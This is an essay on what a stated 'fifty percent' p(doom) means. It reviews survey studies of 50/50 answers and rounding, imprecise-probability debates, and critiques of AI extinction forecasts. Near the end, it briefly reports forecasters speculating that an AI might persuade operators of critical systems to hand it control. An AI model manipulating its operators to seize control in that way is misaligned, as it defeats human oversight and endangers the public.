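Researchers who have already collected answers to an open question can't add a numerical scale afterward. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, devised two procedures for correcting such data. Both estimate how many people would have said 50 on such a scale and move the excess 50s to other numbers.

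An invented sample shows the idea. Suppose 100 people give the chance of catching some illness, all in multiples of ten.

| Answer (percent) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before | 24 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People, after | 30 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

1. Estimate the genuine fifties from the shape of the other answers. Four people said 40 and four said 60, so about four probably meant 50.
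2. Subtract these from the 24 people who said 50, which leaves an excess of 20.
3. Share out the 20 in proportion to the answers of the other 80 people. Every count grows by a quarter.

The average answer falls from 35.6 to 32 percent, and the median from 30 to 20.

The third step depends on what people with no idea would say if pressed. In the example, they would answer like everyone else. If they would instead pick any of the nine numbers with equal probability, their average would still be 50 and the group's average would stay at 35.6. There is some evidence of such scattering in the Dutch experiment. The average stated chance of dying within ten years was 24.0 percent with the open question and 24.6 percent with the line, and the averages did not differ systematically across all the questions. A blip can therefore distort the shape of a set of answers, and how many people seem to think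 an event is as likely as not, while barely affecting the mean.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested the procedures on their own earlier data and then applied them to judgments by experts on groundwater pollution and on using microbes to clean it up. They evidently didn't assume that expertise keeps people from saying "fifty-fifty". But the procedures only work on groups. In the example, about four of the 24 people who said 50 meant it, but the table doesn't show which ones.

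### Rounding as a rival explanation

Another finding from the Dutch experiment doesn't fit the "I don't know" reading so well. Answers of 0 also became rarer on the line, falling from 13 to 5 percent after rounding to whole numbers, a bigger drop than for 50. Hardly anyone says "zero" to mean they have no idea. But 0 and 50 are both round numbers, and people who have to invent a number may just prefer round ones.

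Economists have developed this explanation with data from the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed thousands of older Americans every two years since 1992. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence that respondents round their answers to its questions about the future. They proposed using all of a person's answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds. Someone who only says 0, 50 or 100 may mean anything from 25 to 75 percent by "50". If someone also gives answers like 20 and 70, their "50" more plausibly means 45 to 55 percent.

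A rounded fifty still carries information, unlike a fifty that means "I don't know". Even someone who rounds very coarsely and says "50" about AI catastrophe has ruled out a 5 percent chance.

People also round more in the middle of the scale. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied answers to the same survey from 2002 to 2014. About half the respondents gave finer answers below 25 and above 75 than in between, and only about 5 percent did the opposite. So a person who carefully distinguishes 2 percent from 4 might still use "50" for anything between 40 and 60. (The same economists have also asked people directly for a range of probabilities.)

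Rounding and ignorance produce different patterns of answers, and Kleinjans and van Soest (2010) used this difference to separate them in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*. If many people round to the nearest 50, those who believe 60 percent will say 50, but those who believe 15 percent will say 0 and those who believe 85 percent will say 100. Heavy rounding should therefore produce heaps at 0 and 100 as well as at 50. A large heap at 50 with few answers at 0 and 100 needs some other explanation. The two economists fitted a statistical model based on this idea to answers from 14,584 people, who were asked the same questions in up to seven rounds of interviews between 1994 and 2006.

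| Chance of ... | Share answering 50 | Estimated share saying "fifty-fifty" regardless of their belief |
|---|---|---|
| health limiting one's work in the next ten years | 31.8% | 22.1% |
| working full-time past age 62 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| receiving an inheritance in the next ten years | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| leaving an inheritance of $10,000 or more | 6.7% | less than 0.1% |

Rounding explains nearly all the answers of 50 percent to questions about leaving an inheritance, and most of those about receiving one or working past 62. It explains less than a third of those about health, where many people said 50 but few said 0 or 100. This difference makes sense, because most people know whether they have rich parents or a house to leave, but few know how their health will hold up. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is more like guessing about one's future health.

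The model also supports the idea that some people say "fifty" as a polite way of declining to answer. People who tended to refuse questions or say "don't know" were also more likely to give fifties unrelated to their beliefs. Kleinjans and van Soest suggest that "50/50" can be more socially acceptable than admitting ignorance. A researcher whose podcast host wants a number might well feel the same pressure.

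### Fifties that contradict other answers

The model assumes that 50 is the only number people give when they have no idea. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, avoids this assumption by looking for people who contradict themselves. An American survey asked people to imagine putting $1,000 into a mutual fund and to state the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth in a year. It then asked them for the chance that the investment would be worth more than various sums.

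Suppose a man says the investment's lowest possible value is $600. When the interviewer asks for the chance that it will be worth more than $500, he should say something close to 100 percent. If he says 50, the two answers can't come from the same belief. Gouret allowed for people using "lowest" loosely by counting any answer of 90 percent or more as consistent, but 50 is still 40 points below that cutoff.

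By this test, at least 65 percent of the fifties carried no information. That is far more than Kleinjans and van Soest found for inheritances, but close to what they found for health. Many people also have little basis for judging the stock market, so the two studies may agree more than they seem to. Gouret also found that at least 30 percent of the uninformative answers were numbers other than 50, mostly multiples of five or ten. A researcher who says "30 percent" may therefore know as little as one who says "fifty".

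A simpler way to tell the cases apart is to ask people which they mean. In 2008, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study asked people who gave the stock market a 50 percent chance of rising whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were just unsure. Gouret objects that the interviewers didn't ask this of people who had given other numbers.

People's own explanations for giving round numbers don't always support the "I don't know" reading. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, studied a German survey that asked 2,174 households why they had given round probabilities for various inflation rates. Only 14.2 percent gave uncertainty as the main reason, while 41.1 percent said the round numbers were their actual expectations and 24.1 percent said they had wanted to simplify. Those who cited uncertainty did not spread their probabilities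 over a wider range of inflation rates than the others did. But these households were dividing 100 percent among many possible rates, which gives people less opportunity to use the phrase "fifty-fifty" than a yes-or-no question does.

### Drifting towards a default

*Cognitive Uncertainty*, by the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, suggests that ignorance comes in degrees and affects answers other than fifty percent. In their experiments, people worked on problems with known correct probabilities and said how unsure they were of their answers. The more unsure they were, the less their answers responded to the true probabilities. People overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones.

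One can picture this as a weighted average of the person's own estimate and a default:

stated probability = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × default,

where w runs from 0 for someone completely sure of their estimate to 1 for someone with no confidence in it. Suppose the default is 50 percent and a researcher's evidence about AI points to 10 percent. If w is 0.5, the researcher says 30 percent, and if w is 0.9, the answer is 46. Another researcher whose evidence points to 90 percent would say 54 with the same w of 0.9. The two have opposite views, but after rounding they both say "fifty".

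This would explain why Gouret found uninformative answers at numbers other than 50. It also means being unsure can make a person sound more alarmed. The first researcher isn't trying to warn anyone, and would say 10 percent if they trusted their own judgment more.

### Why the default is fifty

A person can also reach fifty percent by argument, from the principle of indifference that Alexander invokes. AI will either cause a catastrophe or not, so someone with no evidence should give each possibility 50 percent. On this view, "I don't know" and "fifty percent" are the same answer, and the people in the blip were reasoning correctly.

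But the probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose that AI could kill everyone, rule over the survivors, gradually leave people with no say in their future, or lead to a good outcome. Three of these four outcomes are catastrophes, so treating all four as equally likely gives catastrophe a 75 percent chance. Listing one kind of catastrophe and four kinds of good future gives it 20 percent. The person knows no more about AI in one case than in the other, so ignorance alone can't justify either of these numbers, or fifty percent.

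Dice and coins don't raise this problem, because their physical symmetry shows which possibilities to treat alike. A die has six similar faces, so nobody would divide its results into "six" and "not six" and give each a probability of one half. Extinction and survival have no such symmetry. Defenders of the principle would have to explain why one list of possible futures is the right one. That requires knowledge of the subject, but the principle was supposed to work without it.

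Experiments show that ordinary judgments have the same weakness. In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich compared two ways of asking about the weather. Some people gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities. Others gave the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which brings all seven days to mind. Both questions ask about the same event, but the first pulled answers towards one half and the second towards one seventh. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities.

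Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen found the same effect in five studies published in 2005. They suggested that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about a subject, but it appeared even among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping others state probabilities. Enke and Graeber also shifted people's answers by changing the number of possible outcomes, which suggests that people had defaulted to 50 percent because there were two outcomes.

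The question "What is your p(doom)?" divides the future into two outcomes, doom and everything else, so people who are unsure should tend to answer near 50 percent. An interviewer could test this by asking another group of researchers to divide 100 percent among five futures, only one of them a catastrophe. If that group gave catastrophe a much lower number, part of the original fifty would be due to the wording of the question.

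### "All bets are off"

Some people openly use indifference to arrive at fifty percent for AI. In one online exchange, a participant argued that the outcome becomes unpredictable once an AI powerful enough to transform the world exists. The participant reasoned that we shouldn't then assume survival is more likely, so it makes sense to call the chance of survival 50/50 unless we claim to know something about superintelligence.

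Another participant replied with an argument of the same form. If all bets are off, no number of survivors should be treated as more likely than any other either. If every number from zero up to the largest possible population is equally likely, extinction is one possibility among billions and has almost no chance of happening. If each living person instead has a separate 50/50 chance of survival, about half of humanity survives, and the chance that everyone dies is again practically zero. The participant didn't believe either argument, but challenged the first speaker to explain how the first speaker's argument was different.

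The first speaker granted that the choice of starting distribution matters, but defended their own by saying that disasters have wiped out whole species before, so all-or-nothing outcomes are realistic. This is a sensible reply, but it relies on facts about the world, so the speaker can no longer claim to be reasoning from ignorance. In the end they suggested calling the situation Knightian uncertainty, a term for uncertainty that nobody can put a number on, which means their "50/50" had meant "I don't know."

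Not everyone who says "fifty" would back down like this. A researcher who has studied the arguments and thinks they balance would answer the objection by discussing them. Asking why the chance is 50 percent rather than 20 or 75 is therefore a good test of whether someone means "I don't know." Unlike the redistribution method, it can be used on a single person.

### Lay people and experts

Most of this evidence comes from members of the public judging their own health or finances. They had little reason to think about the questions beforehand, and they answered many in a row. An AI researcher who says "fifty percent" may have argued about the question for years. AI researchers are also numerate and highly educated, and people with either quality tend to give fewer fifties. In the Dutch experiment, more numerate people still answered 50 more often to the open question than on the line, but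 the gap was smaller, at three percentage points.

Round numbers may mean something different when professionals use them. Dovern and Glas confirmed in their German data that households that give round numbers for inflation tend to be more uncertain, but they cite research in which professional forecasters who gave round numbers tended to be less uncertain. The explanation offered in that research is that professionals give round numbers when they rely on judgment, and that people who rely on their judgment tend to be overconfident.

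Fox and Clemen's decision analysts show that expertise in a neighbouring field is no guarantee, and nobody knows about AI catastrophe the way a doctor knows about flu. The 2018 study at least suggests a simple precaution, which is to show researchers a line from 0 to 100 percent instead of asking them for a number. In a related experiment, Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021) also found that numbers were less prone to the blip than words. Only AI researchers' own answers can show whether they produce a blip too.

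## The case that fifty percent stands for a wide range

A researcher can know enough about AI to give an estimate and still have no reason to prefer 50 percent to 35 or 70. If she is sure only that the chance of catastrophe is between 10 and 90 percent, she may give an interviewer the midpoint.

Philosophers and statisticians who work on imprecise probability think she has described her belief correctly, though a precise Bayesian would tell her to look harder for a single number. They represent a belief with a set of probability functions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. Each function assigns consistent probabilities to all the claims in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions.

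The lower probability of a claim is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. They are connected by a simple rule:

upper probability of catastrophe = 1 − lower probability of no catastrophe.

If the committee's figures for catastrophe run from 10 to 80 percent, its figures for no catastrophe run from 20 to 90, because the member who gives catastrophe 80 percent gives its absence 20. The lowest figures for each, 10 and 20 percent, add up to 30. That is 70 points short of 100, which is the width of the range and indicates how much the evidence leaves open. A single credence leaves no such gap, because its figures for catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100.

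### Three people who say "fifty"

Suppose Ana's credence in an AI catastrophe is exactly 50 percent. Ben's credal set runs from 40 to 60 percent and Clara's from 10 to 90, but they report the midpoint, so all three say "fifty". If a colleague says 20 percent, Ana and Ben disagree with him, but Clara doesn't, because 20 percent is one of the figures she considers reasonable.

They also respond differently to news. Suppose all three consider a new report three times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Ana updates her one credence by Bayes' theorem, which triples the odds, p/(1 − p). Ben and Clara do the same for every member of their committees. Clara's lowest member rises from 10 percent (odds of 1:9) to 25 percent (3:9), and her highest from 90 percent (9:1) to about 96 percent (27:1). Then a second report of the same strength arrives.

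| | Before | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Ben | 40–60% | 67–82% | 86–93% |
| Ben's midpoint | 50% | 74% | 89% |
| Clara | 10–90% | 25–96% | 50–99% |
| Clara's midpoint | 50% | 61% | 74% |

If they still report midpoints, they now say 90, 89 and 74. Someone who read Clara's first "fifty" as a credence would think she had underreacted to the news, even though every member of her committee updated exactly as Bayes' theorem requires.

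Midpoints can also break the rules of probability when the credal set behind them doesn't. Suppose Clara divides the futures without a catastrophe into splendid and mediocre ones, and has no view on which are likelier. Each kind then has a range of 0 to 90 percent. If she gives the midpoint of each range, she says 50 for catastrophe and 45 for each of the other two, which adds up to 140 percent. People who say "fifty" with no idea at all can also give answers that add up to more than 100 percent, so such a total doesn't show whether a speaker has a range in mind or no idea.

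The midpoint is even less informative when a range starts near zero. The midpoint of a range from one in a million to 20 percent is about 10 percent, but someone who thinks in orders of magnitude would put the middle at about one in two thousand.

### Why the evidence may not pick out a number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example in which any exact credence looks unreasonable, though he later argues against ranges. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics on such bags, and the possibilities have no obvious symmetry, so it would be hard to defend a credence of 54 percent that the next object will be toothpaste, or one of 18 or 91. More computing power wouldn't help, because the problem is the evidence, not the person's ability to process it.

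Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce all conclude that beliefs based on evidence like this should be imprecise. Levi wrote that refusing to give a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary. Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Joyce holds that the committee should include every credence function that the evidence does not exclude. On this view, Clara may have no exact credence to find, unlike someone guessing their own weight without scales, who does have an exact weight.

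Using a range also avoids relying on the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose we know only that some ice crystals take between one and two hours to fall a kilometre. If every time in that range is equally likely, there is a two in three chance that the fall takes more than an hour and twenty minutes. But the crystals must then fall at between 0.5 and 1 kilometre per hour, and if every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance is one in two. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, uses pairs of quantities like these to argue that a precise Bayesian cannot be neutral about both. Someone whose credal set contains every possible distribution can be neutral about both.

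Conflicting evidence can produce a wide range as easily as thin evidence can. If one reliable witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness says it favours tails, a listener has more evidence than someone who has heard nothing, but may hold just as wide a range. Clara's range could therefore be wide because she is new to AI, or because she has spent years on two lines of argument, one pointing to 10 percent and the other to 90, without finding a way to weigh them against each other.

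The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports an exact credence, and that people are excused from having it only because the calculation is too hard for them. This seems plausible for a messy criminal case, where a better reasoner might reach a more precise credence from the same files, but less so for the stranger's bag, where it's unclear what a better reasoner would calculate.

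The way people bet offers some support for ranges. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the other 60 blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is likelier than blue and the second implies the reverse. The preferences make sense if the chance of red is exactly one third, the chance of blue is anywhere from zero to two thirds, and people prefer to know the odds. But some experiments have found this pattern to be less common than its fame suggests. People may also just suspect that whoever offers a bet on blue knows how many marbles are blue.

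### The slightly weighted coin

Ana and Clara give different answers when asked whether an AI catastrophe is more likely than a fair coin landing heads. Ana says the two are equally likely. Clara says she can't tell, because some of her committee's figures are above 50 percent and some are below.

With a coin that lands heads 52 percent of the time, Ana says at once that heads is more likely than catastrophe, because any small advantage breaks an exact tie. Ben can't tell which is more likely until the coin lands heads more than 60 percent of the time, and Clara can't tell until it passes 90 percent. Weighting the coin towards tails finds the bottom of each person's range in the same way.

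The philosopher Mark Kaplan describes this as the difference between indifference and indecision. An indifferent person has judged two options to be equal, while an undecided person has made no judgment. The difference can show up in their choices, because a small improvement to one option will lead the indifferent person to pick it but may not sway the undecided person. Economists and psychologists who infer beliefs only from choices sometimes deny the difference, because both people will pick something if they have to.

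The test works for extinction because it requires only a comparison, and nobody has to collect a prize. But it can't distinguish a range from poor self-knowledge. Someone with a real credence of 57 percent who can't introspect accurately would also hesitate over a coin weighted to 52 percent. If they hesitate over every weighting from 10 to 90 percent, though, the supposed hidden credence does little to explain how they think.

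### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that people whose probabilities are ranges can't make sensible choices. He imagines someone who cares only about money and knows she will be offered two bets in a row on the same claim, such as rain tomorrow.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

If someone's credence in rain is p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars. Bet A is therefore worth taking if p is below 60 percent, and bet B if p is above 40 percent. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so a precise Bayesian will never turn down both bets.

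Suppose Clara's range for rain is also 10 to 90 percent. The expected value of bet A then runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $12.50, so it seems reasonable for her to refuse it. The same is true of bet B. But if she refuses both, she misses a guaranteed $5. This problem doesn't arise with a range of 40 to 60 percent, because neither bet has a negative expected value anywhere in that range. It would arise if the bets won $11 and lost $10, and Elga notes that some such pair exists for every range.

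Clara could avoid the problem by betting according to her midpoint, but Elga thinks this would defeat the purpose of having a range. With a range of 10 to 80 percent, the midpoint rule makes a ticket that pays $100 worth exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45 percent, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45. A researcher who says "fifty" to satisfy an interviewer loses nothing by it, but one who then treats fifty as her betting odds is behaving like Ana. (Strictly, she is doing worse. As Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, acknowledges, the philosopher Sarah Moss found a case in which someone who follows the midpoint rule makes bets that fit no precise credences at all.)

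Another possible response is that refusing bet A narrows Clara's range to the figures that support the refusal, 60 to 90 percent, so she then accepts bet B. Elga replies that choices aren't evidence about the weather, whereas this proposal implies that putting on a raincoat would make Clara more confident of rain.

She could also keep her range and resolve to take B if she has refused A. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has to decide whether to take B. In the first case she has already refused A, and in the second nobody offered her A. Taking B has the same consequences for her in both cases, so Elga asks why, if she may refuse B in the second case, she may not refuse it in the first.

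Elga's critics found a rule that his argument does not rule out, and he agrees in the *Errata*. Under this rule, Clara thinks ahead and judges each option by its lowest expected value across her committee.

1. If she takes bet A, she will also take bet B, because together they guarantee $5.
2. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, because its lowest expected value is a loss of $7.50.
3. Her first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so she takes bet A.

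In some other cases, the rule has the awkward consequence that people should pay to avoid learning something relevant. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend ranges differently. They argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that a person with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. They also think that allowing someone to refuse both bets doesn't make a rule bad. They add that if Elga were right, a parallel argument would show that any two good things can be compared.

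Elga's case seems too narrow to justify rejecting ranges as beliefs. Every member of Clara's committee agrees that taking both bets is better than refusing both, so Clara, like Ana, can see that taking both guarantees $5. Clara goes wrong only if she considers each bet in isolation.

### White's painted coin

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White raised a different problem, about learning. Suppose Clara has a range of 10 to 90 percent for the claim that a medieval bridge had seven arches. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin and paints over both sides so that Clara can't tell heads from tails. He writes "seven" on one side and "not seven" on the other, putting the true answer on the heads side. Then he tosses the coin, and it lands with "seven" facing up.

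Before the toss, Clara's credence in heads was exactly 50 percent. Now she can reason that if the bridge had seven arches, "seven" is on the heads side and the coin has landed heads. If it didn't, "seven" is on the tails side and the coin has landed tails. "The coin landed heads" and "the bridge had seven arches" are now either both true or both false, so they must have the same probability. The toss gives her no evidence about the bridge, so her range for it is still 10 to 90 percent. Her credence in heads has therefore widened from exactly 50 percent to the same range, which is called dilation.

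Seeing "Not seven" would have had the same effect, so Clara knows before the toss that she will end up with a range of 10 to 90 percent for heads. White appeals to a principle called Reflection, which says that people's present credences should match the credences they expect to have later. By that principle, Clara should already have the wide range before the toss, but that range would be absurd for a fair coin.

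Defenders of ranges reply that each committee member obeys Reflection. A member who gives seven arches a 10 percent chance will give heads 10 percent after seeing "seven" and 90 percent after seeing "not seven". The two words are equally likely to appear, so the average is 50 percent, which is the member's current credence in heads. The committee's range is the same after either word, but members at the low end after one are at the high end after the other. Joyce adds that the visible word is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence in seven arches is exactly 50 percent. Everyone else on the committee treats it as evidence, but they disagree about whether it favors heads or tails.

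This answers the charge of inconsistency, but dilation can still lead someone to avoid free information. Clara would happily have bet on heads at slightly favourable odds before looking at the coin, but might refuse the same bet afterwards, so she may prefer not to look. The statistician I. J. Good proved that, roughly, free information is always worth having for precise Bayesians. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine whether a different updating rule, or a ban on the credal sets that dilate, would avoid this problem.

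Dilation also means that a wider range isn't always a sign of less knowledge. If a new paper ties AI catastrophe to a question on which a researcher has no firm view, she can reason well and still end up with a wider range than she had before reading it.

### How wide is too wide?

No amount of ordinary evidence can change a range that runs from 0 to 100 percent. Updating by Bayes' theorem leaves the probabilities of 0 and 100 percent where they are, and the others still fill everything in between. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a fair description of complete ignorance, and observed that evidence can still change slightly narrower ranges. If the range is 1 to 99 percent, for example, three independent reports that are each ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't will raise the bottom of the range to 91 percent. So anyone who says "fifty"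 because of a wide range, and who thinks evidence could change their mind, must be excluding some probabilities at both ends.

If 50 percent is arbitrary, a range from 10 to 90 percent seems to replace one arbitrary number with two. The usual reply is that any exact model of a vague belief involves some arbitrary choices. Clara could have said 12 to 88 without meaning anything different, but if she chose 50 over 35, she would be claiming something about AI that she has no grounds for.

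One could also give each member of the committee a weight and take the average. If Clara found every figure from 10 to 90 percent equally believable, her credence would be 50 percent, though with little resilience, like the credence in the coin of unknown bias. This is probably the best answer a precise Bayesian can give her. But it assumes that she can say how believable each figure is, and if she can't weigh the arguments about AI, she may not be able to do that either.

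Critics object that people have to act, and that choosing between two options forces them to have a best guess. Clara can guess if somebody insists, but that doesn't show the guess was her belief all along, just as picking one of two identical tins in a shop doesn't show that she thinks it is the better one. Critics also say that people with precise credences make better decisions. We can check this against results for questions that resolve soon, but not yet for the long-term effects of AI, and anyone who claims that one policy has the higher expected value is already assuming a precise probability.

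The accuracy argument is harder for defenders of ranges to answer. Under the Brier score, a person expects to do best by reporting their actual credence, whether it is 50 percent or any other number. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use an impossibility theorem to argue that no strictly proper rule exists for ranges, and that nobody can therefore consistently judge credences by their accuracy and also represent them as sets. This is a loss for p(doom), because accuracy was the one standard that still made sense when nobody would be alive to settle a bet. It also means that a forecasting tournament can't give Clara the same incentive to report her range honestly that it gives Ana to report her number.

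### Asking people for their range

All this concerns what people ought to believe. To find out whether people actually hold ranges of probabilities, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) added questions to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study. *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* reports their analysis of answers from 1,255 older Americans with no diagnosis of dementia.

1. The interviewer asked for the percent chance that the person would develop dementia.
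2. If the person gave a number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or whether they had been rounding or approximating.
3. People who had been rounding or approximating were invited to answer again without doing so, and could give a range if they were uncertain about the chances.
4. People who had said "don't know" could also give a range, if they meant that they were uncertain about the chances.

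A few people gave a range straight away, and the interviewer then asked them for a single number.

| Belief after the follow-up questions | Everyone | People who first said 50 | People who first said 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact from the start | 34.8% | 27.9% | 73.3% |
| Single number, rounded at first | 14.3% | 23.6% | 8.3% |
| Imprecise | 46.5% | 47.6% | 15.5% |
| Unclassified | 4.4% | 0.9% | 2.9% |

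Nearly half of those who first said "fifty" had an imprecise belief that the ordinary question would not have revealed. But their ranges were mostly narrower than Clara's. The median width was 20 points, the same as for people who first gave other numbers, and only about a tenth of the ranges were 70 points wide or more. In the whole sample, 2 percent of people gave a range of 0 to 100. These results are evidence against the idea that "fifty" is a special signal of extreme uncertainty, at least for this question.

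People may not work out a range and then report its middle. Of the 442 people who gave a number and later a range, only 11 percent had started with the exact midpoint. Another 58 percent had given a different number inside the range, and 31 percent a number outside it. The first answer may have been a quick guess that people corrected after more thought. Among the 78 who gave a range first, over 90 percent then chose a number inside it.

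Giustinelli and colleagues treat the later answers as people's true beliefs, which is open to question. People may have copied the width of the interviewer's examples, which included "between 30 and 40 percent" and "less than 20 percent". But people who called their first number exact could not give a range, so the study may also have missed some imprecise beliefs.

Answers to a question about long-term care insurance are better evidence that the ranges reflected missing information. The researchers also asked some people for the chance that they would buy this insurance, and 42 percent had imprecise beliefs. That share fell to 17 percent when the interviewer told them to suppose that they would develop dementia, and to 25 percent when they supposed that they wouldn't. The same method would work on an AI researcher with a wide range. An interviewer could ask for her range supposing that nobody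 finds a reliable way to align superintelligence before someone builds it, and then supposing that somebody does. If both new ranges are narrow, most of her uncertainty was about alignment.

In a study of beliefs about dementia, more educated people were more likely to have imprecise beliefs, whereas answers of fifty percent that mean "I don't know" are more common among less educated people. If AI researchers resemble other educated people, a researcher's "fifty percent" is more likely to stand for a range of probabilities than for "I don't know". Two short follow-up questions, like those in the dementia study, would usually be enough to find out which the researcher means.

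## The case that the number is a warning with no measurement behind it

Some critics think a stated p(doom) mostly shows how alarmed the speaker is, and that the percent sign makes the alarm look like the result of a measurement. On this view, a researcher who says "fifty percent" is doing much the same thing as one who says "this is terrifying". This differs from reading the number as a credence, a wide range or an admission of ignorance, all of which concern how likely a catastrophe is.

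The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most detailed case against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter. If they predicted an 80 percent chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before taking the prediction seriously. They think people forget to ask for evidence about AI because most percentages come from reliable methods, so a number seems better founded than a description in words.

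Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of p(doom) in public policy. Nobody has to explain their odds on the Kentucky Derby, since anyone can ignore them. But a government that restricted the open release of AI models because of a p(doom) estimate would burden people who could reasonably reject the figure. It would owe those people a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can't supply one.

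### Cases, models and judgment

Most estimates of risk rest on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. Choosing is harder for political events. When people tried to estimate the chance of Greece leaving the euro, no country had ever left, so an exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

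People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as precedents for estimating the chance of extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the two main unknowns, whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about data on AI itself in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems and not the future ones people fear.

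A good model can make up for missing cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. For AI, researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control that system.

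Philosophers have since proposed a more direct model. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive and uses them to roughly estimate p(doom). As a simplified example, suppose humanity has four independent chances to avoid destruction, such as a ban on dangerous AI or a reliable method of alignment, and dies out only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing, p(doom) is about 6 percent. For p(doom) to reach 50 percent, each must have about an 84 percent chance of failing. This calculation is useful for showing what a person who says "fifty" would have to believe, but the 84 percent is just as much a judgment as the fifty.

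That leaves only judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the 2022 tournament on existential risk, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. In their written reasons, participants speculated that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to give it control, or might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor see no special knowledge in these reasons that would make one participant's hunch better than anyone else's.

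### Would a bad forecaster be found out?

A forecaster who can't explain a forecast may still have a good record. But a record of predicting elections correctly wouldn't make anyone believe the same person's forecast about aliens, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as unlike anything forecasters have practised on.

They add a mathematical argument about two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that they never go below 1 percent, so they exaggerate the chance of every rarer event. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would get the better Brier score. The 1 percent minimum changes only one forecast in a hundred, and it adds at most 0.0001 points of error to each of those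 on average, far less than the scores vary by luck.

The figure of a trillion depends heavily on the set-up, though. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1 percent chance, about a thousand questions would be enough. Fewer would be needed to detect the error of a forecaster who gave 1 percent to events with a true chance of one in a million. Over 300 such forecasts, that forecaster would expect about three of the events to happen, and almost certainly none would.

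The argument also has little force against someone who says "fifty percent", because a person who kept giving even odds to things that hardly ever happen would look foolish within ten questions. The missing reference class is the more serious problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become "a way to signal one's identity and commitment to the cause". They also note that the usual scoring rules encourage a forecaster with a wide range of possible values to report the mean, which a few high values can pull well above the median. But a precise Bayesian would say the mean is the correct credence, so reporting it doesn't show bias.

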